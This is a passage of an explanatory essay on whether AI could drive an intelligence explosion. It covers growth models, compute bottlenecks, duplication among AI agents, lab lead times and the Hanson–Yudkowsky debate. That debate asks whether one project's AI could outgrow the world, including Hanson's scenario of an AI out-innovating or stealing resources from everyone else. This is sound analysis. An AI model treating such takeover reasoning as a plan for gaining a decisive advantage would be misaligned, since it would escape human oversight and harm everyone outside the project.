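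The exponent depends on where a city's boundaries are drawn. When Elsa Arcaute and colleagues tried many boundaries for cities in England and Wales, the exponents shifted, and most measures of urban life rose roughly in proportion to population. Inventive people also move to large cities, which adds to those cities' patents without necessarily adding to the country's. So 1.27 is probably too high an estimate of λ for a country that trains more researchers. Still, the city data are a reason to doubt that extra people in one place mainly hinder one another.

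### Copied researchers

Many of these limits come from human training and careers, so AI systems could remove some of them. The table gives the likely effect if one organisation ran many copies of the same AI researcher.

| Limit | What it lowers | With copied AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicated work | λ | Remains, and may get worse if copies have the same ideas |
| Races for credit | λ | Largely disappear inside one organisation, but rival companies could still race |
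| Years of training | φ | Mostly disappear, because each copy has the original's training |
| Attention to famous papers | λ or φ | Machines can read far more, but may still favour familiar approaches |
| Deference to eminent scientists | δ | Managers can assign copies to unfashionable work |
| Rising wages | Research effort per dollar | Disappear, but the price of chips could rise instead |
| Communication | λ | Gets faster, but coordination still takes work |

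The change in training could strongly affect the feedback loop. A trained model's skills are not rival in Romer's sense, because a company can copy them as cheaply as a design. Nobody has measured how much this copying would change λ or 1−φ, but suppose both are 0.75 for human researchers, so r is 1. If copying removes enough of the burden of knowledge to lower 1−φ to 0.6, r rises to 1.25. If the copies also duplicate more of each other's work and λ falls to 0.55, r is only 0.92.

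Fast communication does not prevent duplication. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes four AI agents that shared notes while rewriting a software library in assembly code, the low-level instructions for a processor. Within 13 minutes, two of the agents each built the same two features, and the second versions did not improve the best score. The first overlap began before either agent could see the other's work. The second happened even though one agent had written down its plan, because the other agent would see the plan only if it reread the right note. This is one episode from a run of 290 attempts, so it doesn't show how common duplication is.

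Managers can reduce such mistakes, but they add work. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared groups of agents with single agents on six benchmarks. When the agents worked independently, coordination added 58 percent to the work, and errors were 17.2 times as frequent as with a single agent by the study's measure. Under a central agent, coordination added 285 percent, but errors were only 4.4 times as frequent. If computing use rises in proportion to the added work, a centrally managed group could attempt only about a quarter as many tasks as single agents could on the same chips. Most of the benchmark tasks are much shorter than a research project, so the figures may not apply to research.

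*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) also finds that efficiency does not change in proportion to the number of agents, and that a clearer structure helps. Its remedy comes from *The Mythical Man-Month*, Fred Brooks's 1975 book on software projects, which proposes that one person do the central work while the others assist, as in a surgical team. The need to divide up work and combine the results therefore seems to apply to machines as well as people.

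Similar thinking among AI systems may be a bigger problem. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) found that ideas from AI systems covered a 7.5 percent narrower range than human papers on the same subjects, with an average distance between ideas of 0.554 compared with 0.599. Between ideas from different language models the distance was 0.570, so using several models would close only about a third of the gap. The gap is modest at the current number of AI systems, but a million copies might run out of different ideas much sooner than a million people.

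Shared mistakes also limit how much copies of an AI can gain by checking each other. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of 0.1, averaging the judgements of 1,000 copies is about as accurate as averaging ten independent ones, and adding more copies barely helps. Human researchers also share some mistakes because they read the same textbooks, but their education and experience vary more.

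The case for large groups depends on differences among their members. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) argues that AI agents gain at least as much as people from working in diverse groups, with fewer drawbacks. It cites a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page in which a diverse group outperforms a group of experts on a sufficiently hard problem. The theorem assumes that whenever one member gets stuck, another can make progress. Identical copies of an AI with the same information would tend to get stuck in the same place.

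Developers are trying to keep their agents from all pursuing the same ideas. The instructions in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) keep agents independent at first, let them share findings later and redirect those that converge on the same approach. *SwarmResearch* (2026) tells a managing agent to prevent "idea collapse" without giving the other agents specific ideas. *Agora* (2026) gives agents a public record of one another's work, which could prevent duplication but might also draw them toward the same few results.

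Some evidence suggests that diversity helps. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey, reports that a simulated scientific community called VirSci scored 5.24 for novelty, compared with 4.94 for a single AI scientist, and did best with eight members and a diversity setting of 50 percent. The survey warns that a lack of diversity may be built into current models, in which case adding more agents would not fix it. A novelty score is weak evidence that the ideas would work, and eight agents are far too few to show what λ would be for a million.

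## Inputs that do not multiply with researchers

Even if a million AI researchers had a million different ideas, they would still have to test those ideas. Tests take computing power, laboratories, factories and time, and copying a researcher adds to none of these. Hanson made a similar point about the whole economy with his example of almost free power stations.

AI research could run short of several inputs. Cunningham and colleagues list human labour, for whatever parts of the research AI systems cannot do, and computing power, for running experiments, running the AI researchers and training new models. How much a shortage would slow progress depends on how well plentiful inputs can replace scarce ones.

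### A hundred times as much thinking

Suppose a project takes one year of thinking and one year of waiting for experiments. If the researchers think 100 times as fast, the thinking takes less than four days, but the project still takes just over a year. That makes the project 1.98 times as fast, and even infinitely fast thinking would only double its original speed.

That is too pessimistic if extra thinking lets the researchers get by with fewer experiments. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another by the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma). It is the percentage by which a firm changes the ratio of two inputs when the ratio of their prices changes by 1 percent. Suppose the price of computing power halves relative to researchers' wages. If σ is 2, a laboratory buys four times as much computing power per researcher, and computing's share of its budget rises. If σ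 is 1, it buys twice as much and the share stays the same. If σ is 0.5, it buys only 41 percent more and the share falls. Economists call the inputs substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1.

The usual formula for research effort made from thinking (L) and computing power (K) is

F = [a · L^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−a) · K^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ is 1, this becomes L^a · K^(1−a). Both inputs start at 1, and the share parameter a equals the share of research spending that initially goes to thinking. The table mainly uses a = 0.5, the median value in Davidson and Houlden's estimates for AI software. The last column uses 0.7, which *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests because labour makes up about 70 percent of spending on research and development. Computing power stays fixed throughout.

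| Elasticity | Research effort with 100 times the thinking, a = 0.5 | With a million times the thinking, a = 0.5 | With 100 times the thinking, a = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | 25 |
| 2 | 30 | 250,000 | 53 |

The first row with equal shares describes the two-year project again, because an elasticity of 0.5 represents work in which thinking and experiments alternate. Whenever the elasticity σ is below 1, computing power eventually limits research effort, which cannot exceed (1/(1−a))^(σ/(1−σ)) however much thinking there is. With equal shares, this ceiling is 2 at an elasticity of 0.5 but 512 at 0.9, so the limit could be a long way off.

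*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that a fixed lag of a few years between research effort and its results would postpone very fast progress without preventing it. This is true if the number of AI researchers grows for reasons other than their own discoveries, such as investment in chips. If their discoveries drive the growth, the lag becomes part of Ord's generation time and slows the feedback loop.

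### What is essential and hard to improve

In 1967 the economist William Baumol observed that when productivity rises quickly in one part of the economy, such as farming, that part often shrinks as a share of the total, while slower parts, including many services, grow. Aghion, Jones and Jones apply this to automation in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, arguing that growth may depend less on what we do well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". Computers have become about a hundred billion times faster since the Second World War, yet economic growth has not accelerated. Power plants have improved only modestly, and thermodynamics limits how much better they can get.

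Their model of research consists of many tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between them, σ, is below 1. If machines take over some of the tasks and then automation stops, the tasks left to people soon limit progress. As long as φ is below 1, this automation raises the level of technology but not its long-run growth rate. But if machines keep taking over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks, a fixed group of researchers can concentrate on fewer and fewer of them, which permanently raises the growth rate. With σ and φ both at 0.5, automating 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year would make technology grow by 4 percent a year without additional researchers, but growth would not accelerate.

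In the preliminary paper *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Jones and Tonetti call the slow tasks weak links. Charles Jones gives an example in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026): computers invert matrices extremely fast, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

The two economists calculate how much total output would rise if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks while output from all the others stayed the same. If the automated tasks account for a share s of the economy, output rises by a factor of (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)), where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Software is about 2 percent of the American economy, so infinite productivity there would raise output by about 2 percent if σ is 0.5. The economists estimate that all the thinking people could do remotely on a computer makes up a third of the economy. Infinite productivity at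 that work would raise output by less than a fifth at their preferred σ of 0.3, raise it by 50 percent at 0.5, and more than triple it at 0.75.

These figures leave out what the replaced workers would do next. Many of them could move into the jobs that machines had not taken, which would raise total output further. The calculation also covers only a single change, so it excludes any effect of better software on the pace of research.

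The elasticity of 0.3 comes mostly from studies of how firms combine capital and labour, whose estimates range from about 0.3 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti also point out that the share of business income paid for computers has fallen from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3 percent, even though computing power has grown enormously, as we would expect if the elasticity were below 1. But none of this evidence is about research, where it might be easier or harder to replace one input with another.

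### When a singularity can still happen

In the models with weak links, growth can still explode if machines eventually do every task. Aghion and colleagues find that automating all of research is enough to make output infinite at a finite date, provided φ is above 0. If machines instead do all the production of goods, and technology keeps improving steadily for other reasons, growth accelerates forever but output is finite at every date.

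With an elasticity of exactly 1, partial automation can be enough. Suppose machines do a share p of the tasks in production and a share q of those in research, the number of human researchers is constant, and output is proportional to technology. Growth then explodes if

q / ((1−p) · (1−φ)) > 1

If p is 0.5 and φ is 0.5, machines only need to do more than a quarter of research tasks. But if φ is −2 (an r of one third when λ is 1), automating all research would be enough only if machines also did more than two thirds of production. The economist Philip Trammell found an error in the original proof and corrected it, so the result still holds.

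Aghion and colleagues also consider a superintelligence that becomes infinitely good at thinking while physical work stays essential. Its direct effect on output might be modest. Output could still explode if the superintelligence kept finding ways to improve physical work, but some physical processes may have limits that intelligence cannot remove.

Jones and Tonetti examine three possible futures. If 3 percent of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which they assume is 0.5 percent a year. If machines take over every task by some date, growth explodes. In between, the share of tasks done by people shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it, and growth explodes only if

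r · (θ_L + θ_K · s/(1−s)) > 1

Here s is capital's long-run share of income. θ_K is the percentage by which a 1 percent increase in ideas raises the productivity of machines, and θ_L is the same percentage for people. With r at one third and s at about 0.36, the left side is 0.95 if machines keep improving at their average historical pace across private business. It is 2.06 if all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry.

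The first value is very close to the threshold. If the long-run capital share were 0.38 instead of 0.36, growth would eventually explode, and the actual share in 2023 was 0.42. At the historical pace, though, annual growth reaches only about 2.5 percent by 2075, and the three futures look the same for the next 75 years. At the pace of the computer industry, growth is close to 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people.

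Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks economists expect much less growth than people in the AI industry mainly because the two groups disagree about weak links. The timing of automation also matters a lot. In a reply to Jones, *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects machines to take over tasks much sooner and therefore predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040.

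Better AI might also remove some of the bottlenecks in AI research, including its reliance on people. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models each improvement in technology as increasing the research done per chip and shrinking the share of research tasks that only people can do. But the model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and training, which may be harder to replace than people.

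### Computing power against researchers in AI laboratories

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied that question for AI systems that can do all the thinking in AI research while the number of chips stays fixed. The table gives their conditions for an explosion, where a is again thinking's share. The last column uses Davidson and Houlden's median values of λ = 0.6 and φ = 0.75, with equal shares.

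| Elasticity | Condition for an explosion | With the median values |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | φ > 1 | 0.75, so no explosion |
| Exactly 1 | φ + a · λ > 1 | 1.05, so a slow explosion |
| Above 1 | φ + λ > 1 | 1.35, so a faster explosion |

Davidson and Houlden's median r of 1.2 for AI software corresponds to the middle row. Their formula gives thinking a constant exponent, which is the same as assuming an elasticity of 1. A slightly lower elasticity would eventually stop the acceleration, though possibly only after a great deal of progress. An explosion in the first row would require φ to be above 1, and a fixed group of human researchers could then cause one by themselves. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible.

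The estimate of σ used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages during this period. If the laboratories increased computing power per researcher by a larger proportion than its relative price fell, σ is above 1. The estimate was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so thinking and computing power looked like good substitutes.

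Their second estimate was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The theory doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without more experiments. The two estimates differ because the first measures the computing input as raw computing power, while the second uses the number of experiments that a laboratory could run at close to the size of its largest model.

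The same history can support both answers. Suppose computing power becomes ten times cheaper, wages stay the same, and laboratories buy 100 times as much computing power per researcher. That gives an elasticity of 2. But if the largest models have also become 100 times bigger, a full-sized experiment costs ten times as much as before. Each researcher still has the same number of experiments despite the higher price, so the elasticity is zero.

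It is unclear which measure is better. Allowing for the size of the largest models changed the estimate completely, which should not have happened if raw computing power were the right measure. But Whitfill and Wu had no separate data on research computing, so they assumed that every laboratory always used a third as much computing power for research as for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of full-sized experiments, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong.

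The first estimate is also sensitive to the choice of data and method. It falls to 1.49 when the data start in 2020. A different calculation of computing prices lowers it to 0.89, which is on the other side of the threshold, although Whitfill and Wu describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar. Laboratories may also have bought more computing power because they discovered how well larger models worked, not because of its price. The data cover only four companies and involve much guesswork, so these estimates are weak evidence about whether computing power would stop an explosion.

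### Ways around the bottleneck

AI researchers could try to learn more from smaller experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size shows what would happen at full size, a laboratory can run a thousand times as many useful tests on the same chips. But a single such improvement speeds up progress only once. Whitfill and Wu point out that a constant advantage from small tests leaves their conditions for an explosion unchanged. To keep the loop accelerating, AI systems would have to keep getting better at predicting large results from small ones.

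AI systems could also choose their experiments more carefully. If people test ten ideas for every one that works, and better judgement lets AI systems test only two, the same computing power yields five times as many successes. This gain has a limit too, because a successful idea usually needs at least one test. Beyond that point, better judgement could still help by picking more valuable ideas to test.

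More efficient software can also reduce the computing power that each experiment needs. If doubling efficiency doubles both the number of AI researchers and the number of experiments that the same chips can run, an explosion requires only that λ + φ is above 1, whatever the elasticity between these two inputs. This may be the best reply to the bottleneck argument, but it depends on what researchers need to test. If they need to study the most capable models that their chips can train, each experiment will use as much computing power as before, and efficiency gains will not increase the number of experiments.

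AI researchers guessed, when asked by Forethought, that progress would be 40 percent slower with a tenth of the computing power, but their guesses fit very different elasticities. If λ is 0.6, they fit an elasticity of about 2 when thinking and computing power have equal shares, which means research effort has no ceiling. They also fit an elasticity of 0.5 when computing power's share is 15 percent, which means research effort could rise at most about sevenfold.

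History gives some reason for optimism, since people have removed one technological bottleneck after another. Farm workers once threshed grain by hand, and now one combine harvester does the work of dozens of people. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, and had only improved the machines for tasks already automated, at least 87 percent of productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. Automating new tasks was therefore very important, but the exact figure is doubtful because it relies on ChatGPT's estimates of when businesses automated each task, and it drops to 57 percent if the elasticity is 0.1 instead of 0.3.

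This record makes it hard to believe that any particular bottleneck will last forever. But removing those bottlenecks took decades and produced roughly steady growth. An intelligence explosion would require AI researchers to remove bottlenecks faster and faster, including those that involve building factories and power plants.

### What happened when programmers could write code faster

Programming is one of the few kinds of work in which AI has already made one input much more plentiful. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI tools increased coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. Releases also require design, testing and decisions about what to build, which may not have sped up as much. If both figures describe the same projects, and coding and the other work have equal shares, the implied elasticity of substitution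 between them is about 0.3. The figures would also fit an elasticity of 1 if coding made up only a quarter of the work.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, or sets of code changes, at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged into its software. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from an average of 21.2 in the first four months of 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Part of this increase may have had other causes. After comparing developers with their own earlier output and with colleagues in the same month, He and colleagues attribute a 1.46-fold increase to AI.

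Checking the code then became the bottleneck. The number of pull requests tripled, but the number of human reviewers grew by only half, so each had twice as many to check. The company responded by automating much of this work. The share of pull requests with an automated review rose from 19 to 84 percent, while the share reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 percent. The share that people commented on also fell, from 39 to 21 percent.

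The company therefore overcame its shortage of reviewers within a year, without a sudden drop in quality. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures can miss faults that take longer to appear, and He and colleagues could not determine how valuable the additional code was. AI use raised developers' output by 44 percent in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12 percent in older ones, which was within the margin of error.

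## Whether the loop could run inside a single project

If AI researchers keep removing the bottlenecks in their way, they might cause either an economy-wide explosion or a local one. In an economy-wide explosion, the kind Hanson's growth models describe, ideas and machines spread, so many firms and countries start growing faster at about the same time. In a local explosion, one project that starts with a tiny share of the world's resources becomes more powerful than all the others combined.

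In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated whether an intelligence explosion could happen inside a single project, on a blog they then shared. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. In a later Overcoming Bias post, *Foom Debate, Again* (2013), Hanson summarised Yudkowsky's view as the claim that a cheap, unnoticed machine in a basement could become able to take over the world in, say, a weekend.

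### Why an r above 1 is not enough

An r above 1 describes a field whose researchers use each other's ideas, but a single project does only part of that research. The table uses the earlier example, in which λ is 0.75, φ is 0.5 and technology grows by 35 percent a year, so that growth explodes after 11.4 years. The second and third columns are for a project that uses only its own ideas. The last column shows how fast rivals grow when a project reads everything they publish but hides its own ideas. That project still grows by 35 percent a year at first.

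| Project's share of research effort | Growth using only its own ideas | Years until growth explodes | Rivals' growth if the project hides its ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1% | 361 | 34.7% |
| 10% | 6.2% | 64 | 32.3% |
| 25% | 12.4% | 32 | 28.2% |
| 50% | 20.8% | 19 | 20.8% |

Although r is 1.5 in every row, a project with a hundredth of the research effort would need more than three centuries working alone. Keeping its ideas secret would hardly help, because its rivals would progress almost as fast without them. But a project with half the research effort could gain a large lead through secrecy.

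If leaks let rivals copy every improvement after three months, the leader is ahead only by what it gained in those three months, which is 9 percent at this growth rate. But a project that makes a tenfold improvement in a single discovery is ten times ahead until the secret gets out. Yudkowsky gives an extreme case, which he does not find plausible, in which a simple trick produces superintelligence five seconds after someone finds it. A rival is unlikely to find the same trick in that time.

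During the 2008 debate, Hanson listed other influences on how far the best competitor gets ahead. The gap narrows if competitors share standards or need supplies from each other, while legal barriers to sharing can widen it. A field with two or three serious competitors is also more likely to have a clear leader than one with a hundred. If competitors' results are random draws from a bell curve, the better of two is on average 1.13 standard deviations ahead of the other, the best of ten is 0.54 ahead of the second best, and the best of a hundred is about 0.36 ahead.

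### Projects that improved their own tools

Hanson opened the debate with an imaginary company called UberTool, which plans to improve a set of tools that help improve each other. It would keep the results to itself until it could enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

The nearest real example Hanson knew was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and linked documents to a thousand computer professionals. But it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson noted that the team's inventions had not even made it extremely productive at improving its own tools. He concluded that a good tool needs thousands of small insights, which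 usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines* quotes a similar argument that the software engineer Ramez Naam made about Intel in 2010. Intel's faster chips help its engineers design the next ones, yet the company's growth slowed as it got larger. In Hanania's interview *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* (2023), Hanson extended the point to all companies. A corporation can do far more than any one person and can improve itself, but none has taken over the world. He also argued that people already invest wherever improvement is cheapest, so it would be very surprising if one project could suddenly improve much faster than everything else. He put the chance that a fast AI takeoff ends the world below 1 percent.

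Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was too weak. He thought the most important factor was how quickly a competitor's output becomes a resource for its next round of work, or changes the competitor itself. A mouse helps an engineer edit a document, but the engineer still has to think of what to write. The objection is fair, and it applies to Intel as well. These cases are good evidence that seeing an important idea first does not give a team control of an industry, but weak evidence about a project whose product is more researchers.

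### Minds and cities

Hanson expected small steps mainly because minds are complicated. In the 2010 Overcoming Bias post *Is The City-ularity Near?*, he compared them to cities. He cited an estimate that the land around New York was worth $5.5 trillion in 2002, mainly because people want to be near the people there. The city's layout dates largely from the time of horses and typewriters, and nobody fully understands why it works. A designer with a deep theory of cities might therefore seem able to build a far better one, earn trillions from the land and use the money to design even better cities.

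Hanson wrote that nobody worries about this because a city works well by getting many details right, and no single theory supplies them all. He thought the same of minds, whose parts depend on each other in ways that make a complete redesign very risky.

The comparison with cities is less convincing about speed. A software developer can make a thousand copies of a program, change each one differently and keep the one that works best, which an urban planner can't do with New York. Improvements that took centuries in a city might take weeks in software. The comparison gives a better reason to doubt that an explosion could happen inside a single project. If progress consists of thousands of small improvements, a project with 1 percent of the researchers will find about 1 percent of the improvements and will need to get the rest from others.

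In his 2011 post "The Betterness Explosion", Hanson argued that a general theory of intelligence would be much like a general theory of "betterness". He told a critic on Overcoming Bias that such theories are "unlikely to add great power". The critic replied that a better cup of tea and a better car have nothing in common, while the mechanisms behind intelligent behaviour might have a lot in common. Another reader pointed out that a theory isn't necessary, because someone could add neurons to a digital brain, see whether it runs mazes better, and keep the changes that help.

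### The fifteen reasons in *The Age of Em*

Hanson gathered his arguments in the passage from *The Age of Em* that Muehlhauser reprints. He describes a small team whose AI becomes, within days to months, better than the rest of the world at innovation, stealing resources, or both. He says this resembles a comic book plot and gives fifteen reasons to doubt it.

Three of the reasons concern the history of AI: the overall design, or architecture, of AI systems had made only a modest difference to their performance, new architectures were becoming rarer, and better hardware seemed to be driving progress in algorithms. The first two have held up badly. In 2017, a year after Hanson's book came out, researchers at Google introduced the transformer, an architecture that made it practical to train much larger language models and that most of them still use. But the discovery didn't set off a local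 explosion. Google published the design, and rivals such as OpenAI built on it. The claim about hardware is still unsettled, though Epoch AI suspects something similar.

A second group of arguments is about brains. Hanson argued that they resemble ecosystems and economies, in which a mass of useful detail matters more than the overall design, and that each mental task uses many separate modules. He likewise says in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* that the key to intelligence is having many tools that are not fully general. Language models are evidence against one version of this view, that people have to invent each module separately. Developers train a single network to predict text, and it learns to translate, write programs and solve mathematical problems without their building a module for each. The trained network may still contain many specialised parts, so Hanson could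 be right about what a mind consists of.

DeepMind's game-playing programs show how much one project can gain from a general method, and also how such gains can look larger than they are. According to Vinding, AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go entirely by playing against itself and was superhuman after four days. After 40 days it beat its superhuman predecessor by 100 games to none. However, Vinding points out that the four days came after decades of work on hardware and years of work on algorithms. AlphaZero, a more general successor, won 28 of its 100 chess games against Stockfish and drew the other 72. That was a clear improvement, but rivals could still catch up.

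Three more reasons are that people are bad at tasks their ancestors never faced, that many human biases are useful in social life, and that even very smart AI would have biases. The last prediction has held up so far, since language models make many biased judgements. But this matters little here, because a project can outgrow its rivals without being free of bias.

Four reasons concern research in general. Two, about genius and the value of intelligence in research, came up earlier. The other two are that most economic progress does not come from basic research and that research is not vastly underfunded. Fieldhouse and Mertens found high returns to government research, which casts doubt on the claim about funding, although underfunding across a whole economy would not by itself favour one project.

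In a comment on the passage, the writer J. Storrs Hall described another feedback loop. He expected that once AI started to work, money and talent would pour into the field, as they did into aviation after the Wright brothers showed their aeroplane in France. Better results would then attract more money. This loop runs through the whole industry and brings in competitors as well as funding.

### What the evolution of brains suggests

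The remaining three reasons concern how humans overtook other primates, which is also Yudkowsky's most important example. In "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics", he argues that the evolutionary record would look different if each increase in intelligence had brought much less benefit than the last.

Our ancestors' brains kept growing while their design improved, and ours are now about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. The human brain uses about 20 percent of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same thinking with 19 percent. If more thinking were of little use, natural selection would favour a smaller brain that did the same work with less energy. Since brains grew, each improvement in design must have made additional brain tissue more worthwhile. Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox. When lamps become more efficient, for example, people may spend more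 on lighting because each unit of light costs less.

The argument is good evidence that greater intelligence kept bringing benefits as human brains evolved. It does not show how large those benefits were, as Yudkowsky acknowledges, or whether they continue far beyond the human level. It also measures benefits in surviving offspring, and a more intelligent ancestor might have had more offspring by outwitting neighbours, without inventing anything.

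Yudkowsky uses the same history to explain why one project might get far ahead. When he wrote, China was growing by about 8 percent a year and Australia by 3 percent, because China could easily import knowledge that other countries already had. Chimpanzees could not catch up with early humans this way, because they did not get the genes for better human brains. He expected the AI systems of different projects to be so unlike each other that, like separate species, they could not easily exchange improvements.

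AI systems have since become more alike than Yudkowsky expected. Most leading language models are transformers trained in broadly similar ways, so a method that works for one company often works for another. In 2013 he had already become less confident that an explosion would be local, partly because chess programs improved faster once their developers shared code. He still thought a local explosion more likely, mainly because he expected very large returns from AI systems that improve themselves.

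### Culture and the limits of historical evidence

Hanson attributes human success to our ancestors becoming able to copy each other. In *The Age of Em*, he argues that human brains differ only modestly from those of other primates, and that the difference at first allowed faster innovation without directly making people much better at anything. Once a species copies well enough for useful habits to accumulate, it can pull far ahead of others without much improvement in individual brains. The collective brain is a similar idea about large, connected groups.

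If that is right, part of the human advantage was a one-time gain that AI cannot repeat, because AI systems already learn from human writing. Yudkowsky accepts that this is possible but argues that individual ability also matters, since chimpanzees that could transfer skills directly from brain to brain would probably still never understand linear algebra. He adds that people may have gained only a small part of what better communication can offer, because they can't copy a complete skill into someone else's head or make thousands of Einsteins who share their thoughts.

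His second answer also shows how Hanson's explanation could support a local explosion. Even if sharing explains most of the human advantage over chimpanzees, it could take place within a single company. The company could run a million copies of an AI researcher that share everything they learn with each other and nothing with outsiders, much as early humans shared a culture that chimpanzees had no part in.

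The two men also disagree about how much to trust the historical record. Yudkowsky compares his objection to the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 warning that a pattern observed under one policy may disappear when the policy changes. Past growth came from people whose brains stayed the same, so he thinks we can learn little from it about minds that can redesign themselves. He imagines engineers who think a million times as fast as people, so that a year of thought takes them 31 seconds. In about 21 hours, they would experience as many years as passed between the birth of Socrates and the death of Alan Turing. He argues that it would be odd to expect them to need another 18 months to design the next chip just because human engineers did.

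Hanson replied in *Foom Debate, Again* that dozens of influences on growth have come and gone over the last few million years, but growth has made only three sudden, lasting jumps, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. He sees the ability to redesign a mind as one more influence, so he thinks it is unlikely to cause a fourth jump unless a tested theory of growth gives a reason to expect one. He also said that each jump spread its gains more equally than the last, because ideas had become easier to share.

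Yudkowsky has the better argument about speed, because a change in the researchers is a good reason to expect a different growth rate. The trend Hanson describes towards more equal gains is more relevant to whether one project would win. But it rests on only three cases, and in the first our species replaced every close relative.

### How long laboratories' leads last

The recent record of AI companies mostly fits Hanson's expectation that ideas leak. In September 2024, OpenAI previewed o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, but did not publish its training method. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well on many tests of mathematics and programming. DeepSeek published both its method and the model, so anyone with enough chips could run it. Epoch AI estimated in late 2024 that the best open models, which anyone can download, were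 about a year behind the best closed ones. In October 2025 it put the average gap at around three months.

These gaps may understate the real leads because they are measured between released models, and a company can use a stronger one privately for months. Rivals can also learn from a public model's answers, which they could not do if its developer kept it for internal research. The leading companies are also much larger than the basement project that Hanson ridiculed. They employ thousands of people and spend billions of dollars on computing power, so a leader could have a large enough share of the world's AI research to benefit from keeping its work secret.

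A short delay is also less reassuring if progress accelerates. Suppose a rival follows the path in the earlier example exactly three months behind the leader. At first the leader's technology is 9 percent better than the rival's. One year before growth would explode, it is 2.4 times as good, and one month before, it is 256 times as good. Yudkowsky had this effect in mind when he wrote that a rival only seven days behind might face a technological gulf.

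The lead would stay at 9 percent only if the rival's delay shrank as progress accelerated, from three months at the start to about eight days with one year left. Rivals with their own AI researchers might well copy faster, at least if the leader's improvements were in software. If the improvements were in chips, rivals would also have to build the factories.

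## When AI systems supply the researchers

An AI company that improves its software can enlarge its research workforce without hiring anyone. Suppose its chips run 10,000 copies of a system that does research as well as a person. If one of the copies finds a way to do the same thinking with half the computing power, the same chips can run 20,000. The new copies can start work as soon as the company installs the change, whereas each round of the human loop takes about a generation.

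The company can also use better software to make its researchers more capable. Effective compute, a common measure of the resources behind an AI system, is computing power multiplied by software efficiency. Davidson and Houlden cite an estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that a millionfold rise in effective compute might give a company 1,000 times as many copies of its AI researchers, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. A company that started with 30,000 AI researchers at 30 times human speed would then have 30 million at 120 times human speed.

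The loop's speed depends on what the AI systems improve. Ord says they could rewrite the harness, the program that gives a model its tools and instructions, without any retraining. They could also adjust the model itself, make its successor cheaper to train, or design better chips for existing factories. A new way of manufacturing chips would take much longer than any of these.

### Assistance, partial automation and full automation

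Research is AI-assisted when people still do each task but AI makes them faster. It is partly automated when AI does some tasks from start to finish and people do the rest, and fully automated when AI does everything, including choosing what to study. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the company's progress from one stage towards the next. Until 2023, its staff wrote their own code and documents. They then began asking chatbots for short pieces of code to copy into their programs. Since 2025, AI agents have written and edited whole files.

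People use the phrase "recursive self-improvement" for all of these stages. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, found that some writers apply it to any feedback from AI to AI research, while others require full autonomy or super-exponential growth. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) proposes a test that a system passes only if it helps to build a successor that can make the next improvement more easily, or make a bigger one with the same resources. Each later system must do the same for its own successor, so a single model that speeds up its developers would not pass.

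Even when AI does most of the tasks, research may speed up less than that share suggests. Suppose a project takes a researcher ten days, and AI can do 80 percent of the work. If AI does its part instantly, the project takes two days, which is five times as fast. The table adds some complications one at a time.

| Assumption | Days before | Days after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does its 80 percent instantly | 10 | 2 | 5 times |
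| AI needs a tenth of the time a person would | 10 | 2.8 | 3.6 times |
| People also spend a day checking AI's work | 10 | 3.8 | 2.6 times |
| The project also includes five days of waiting for experiments | 15 | 8.8 | 1.7 times |

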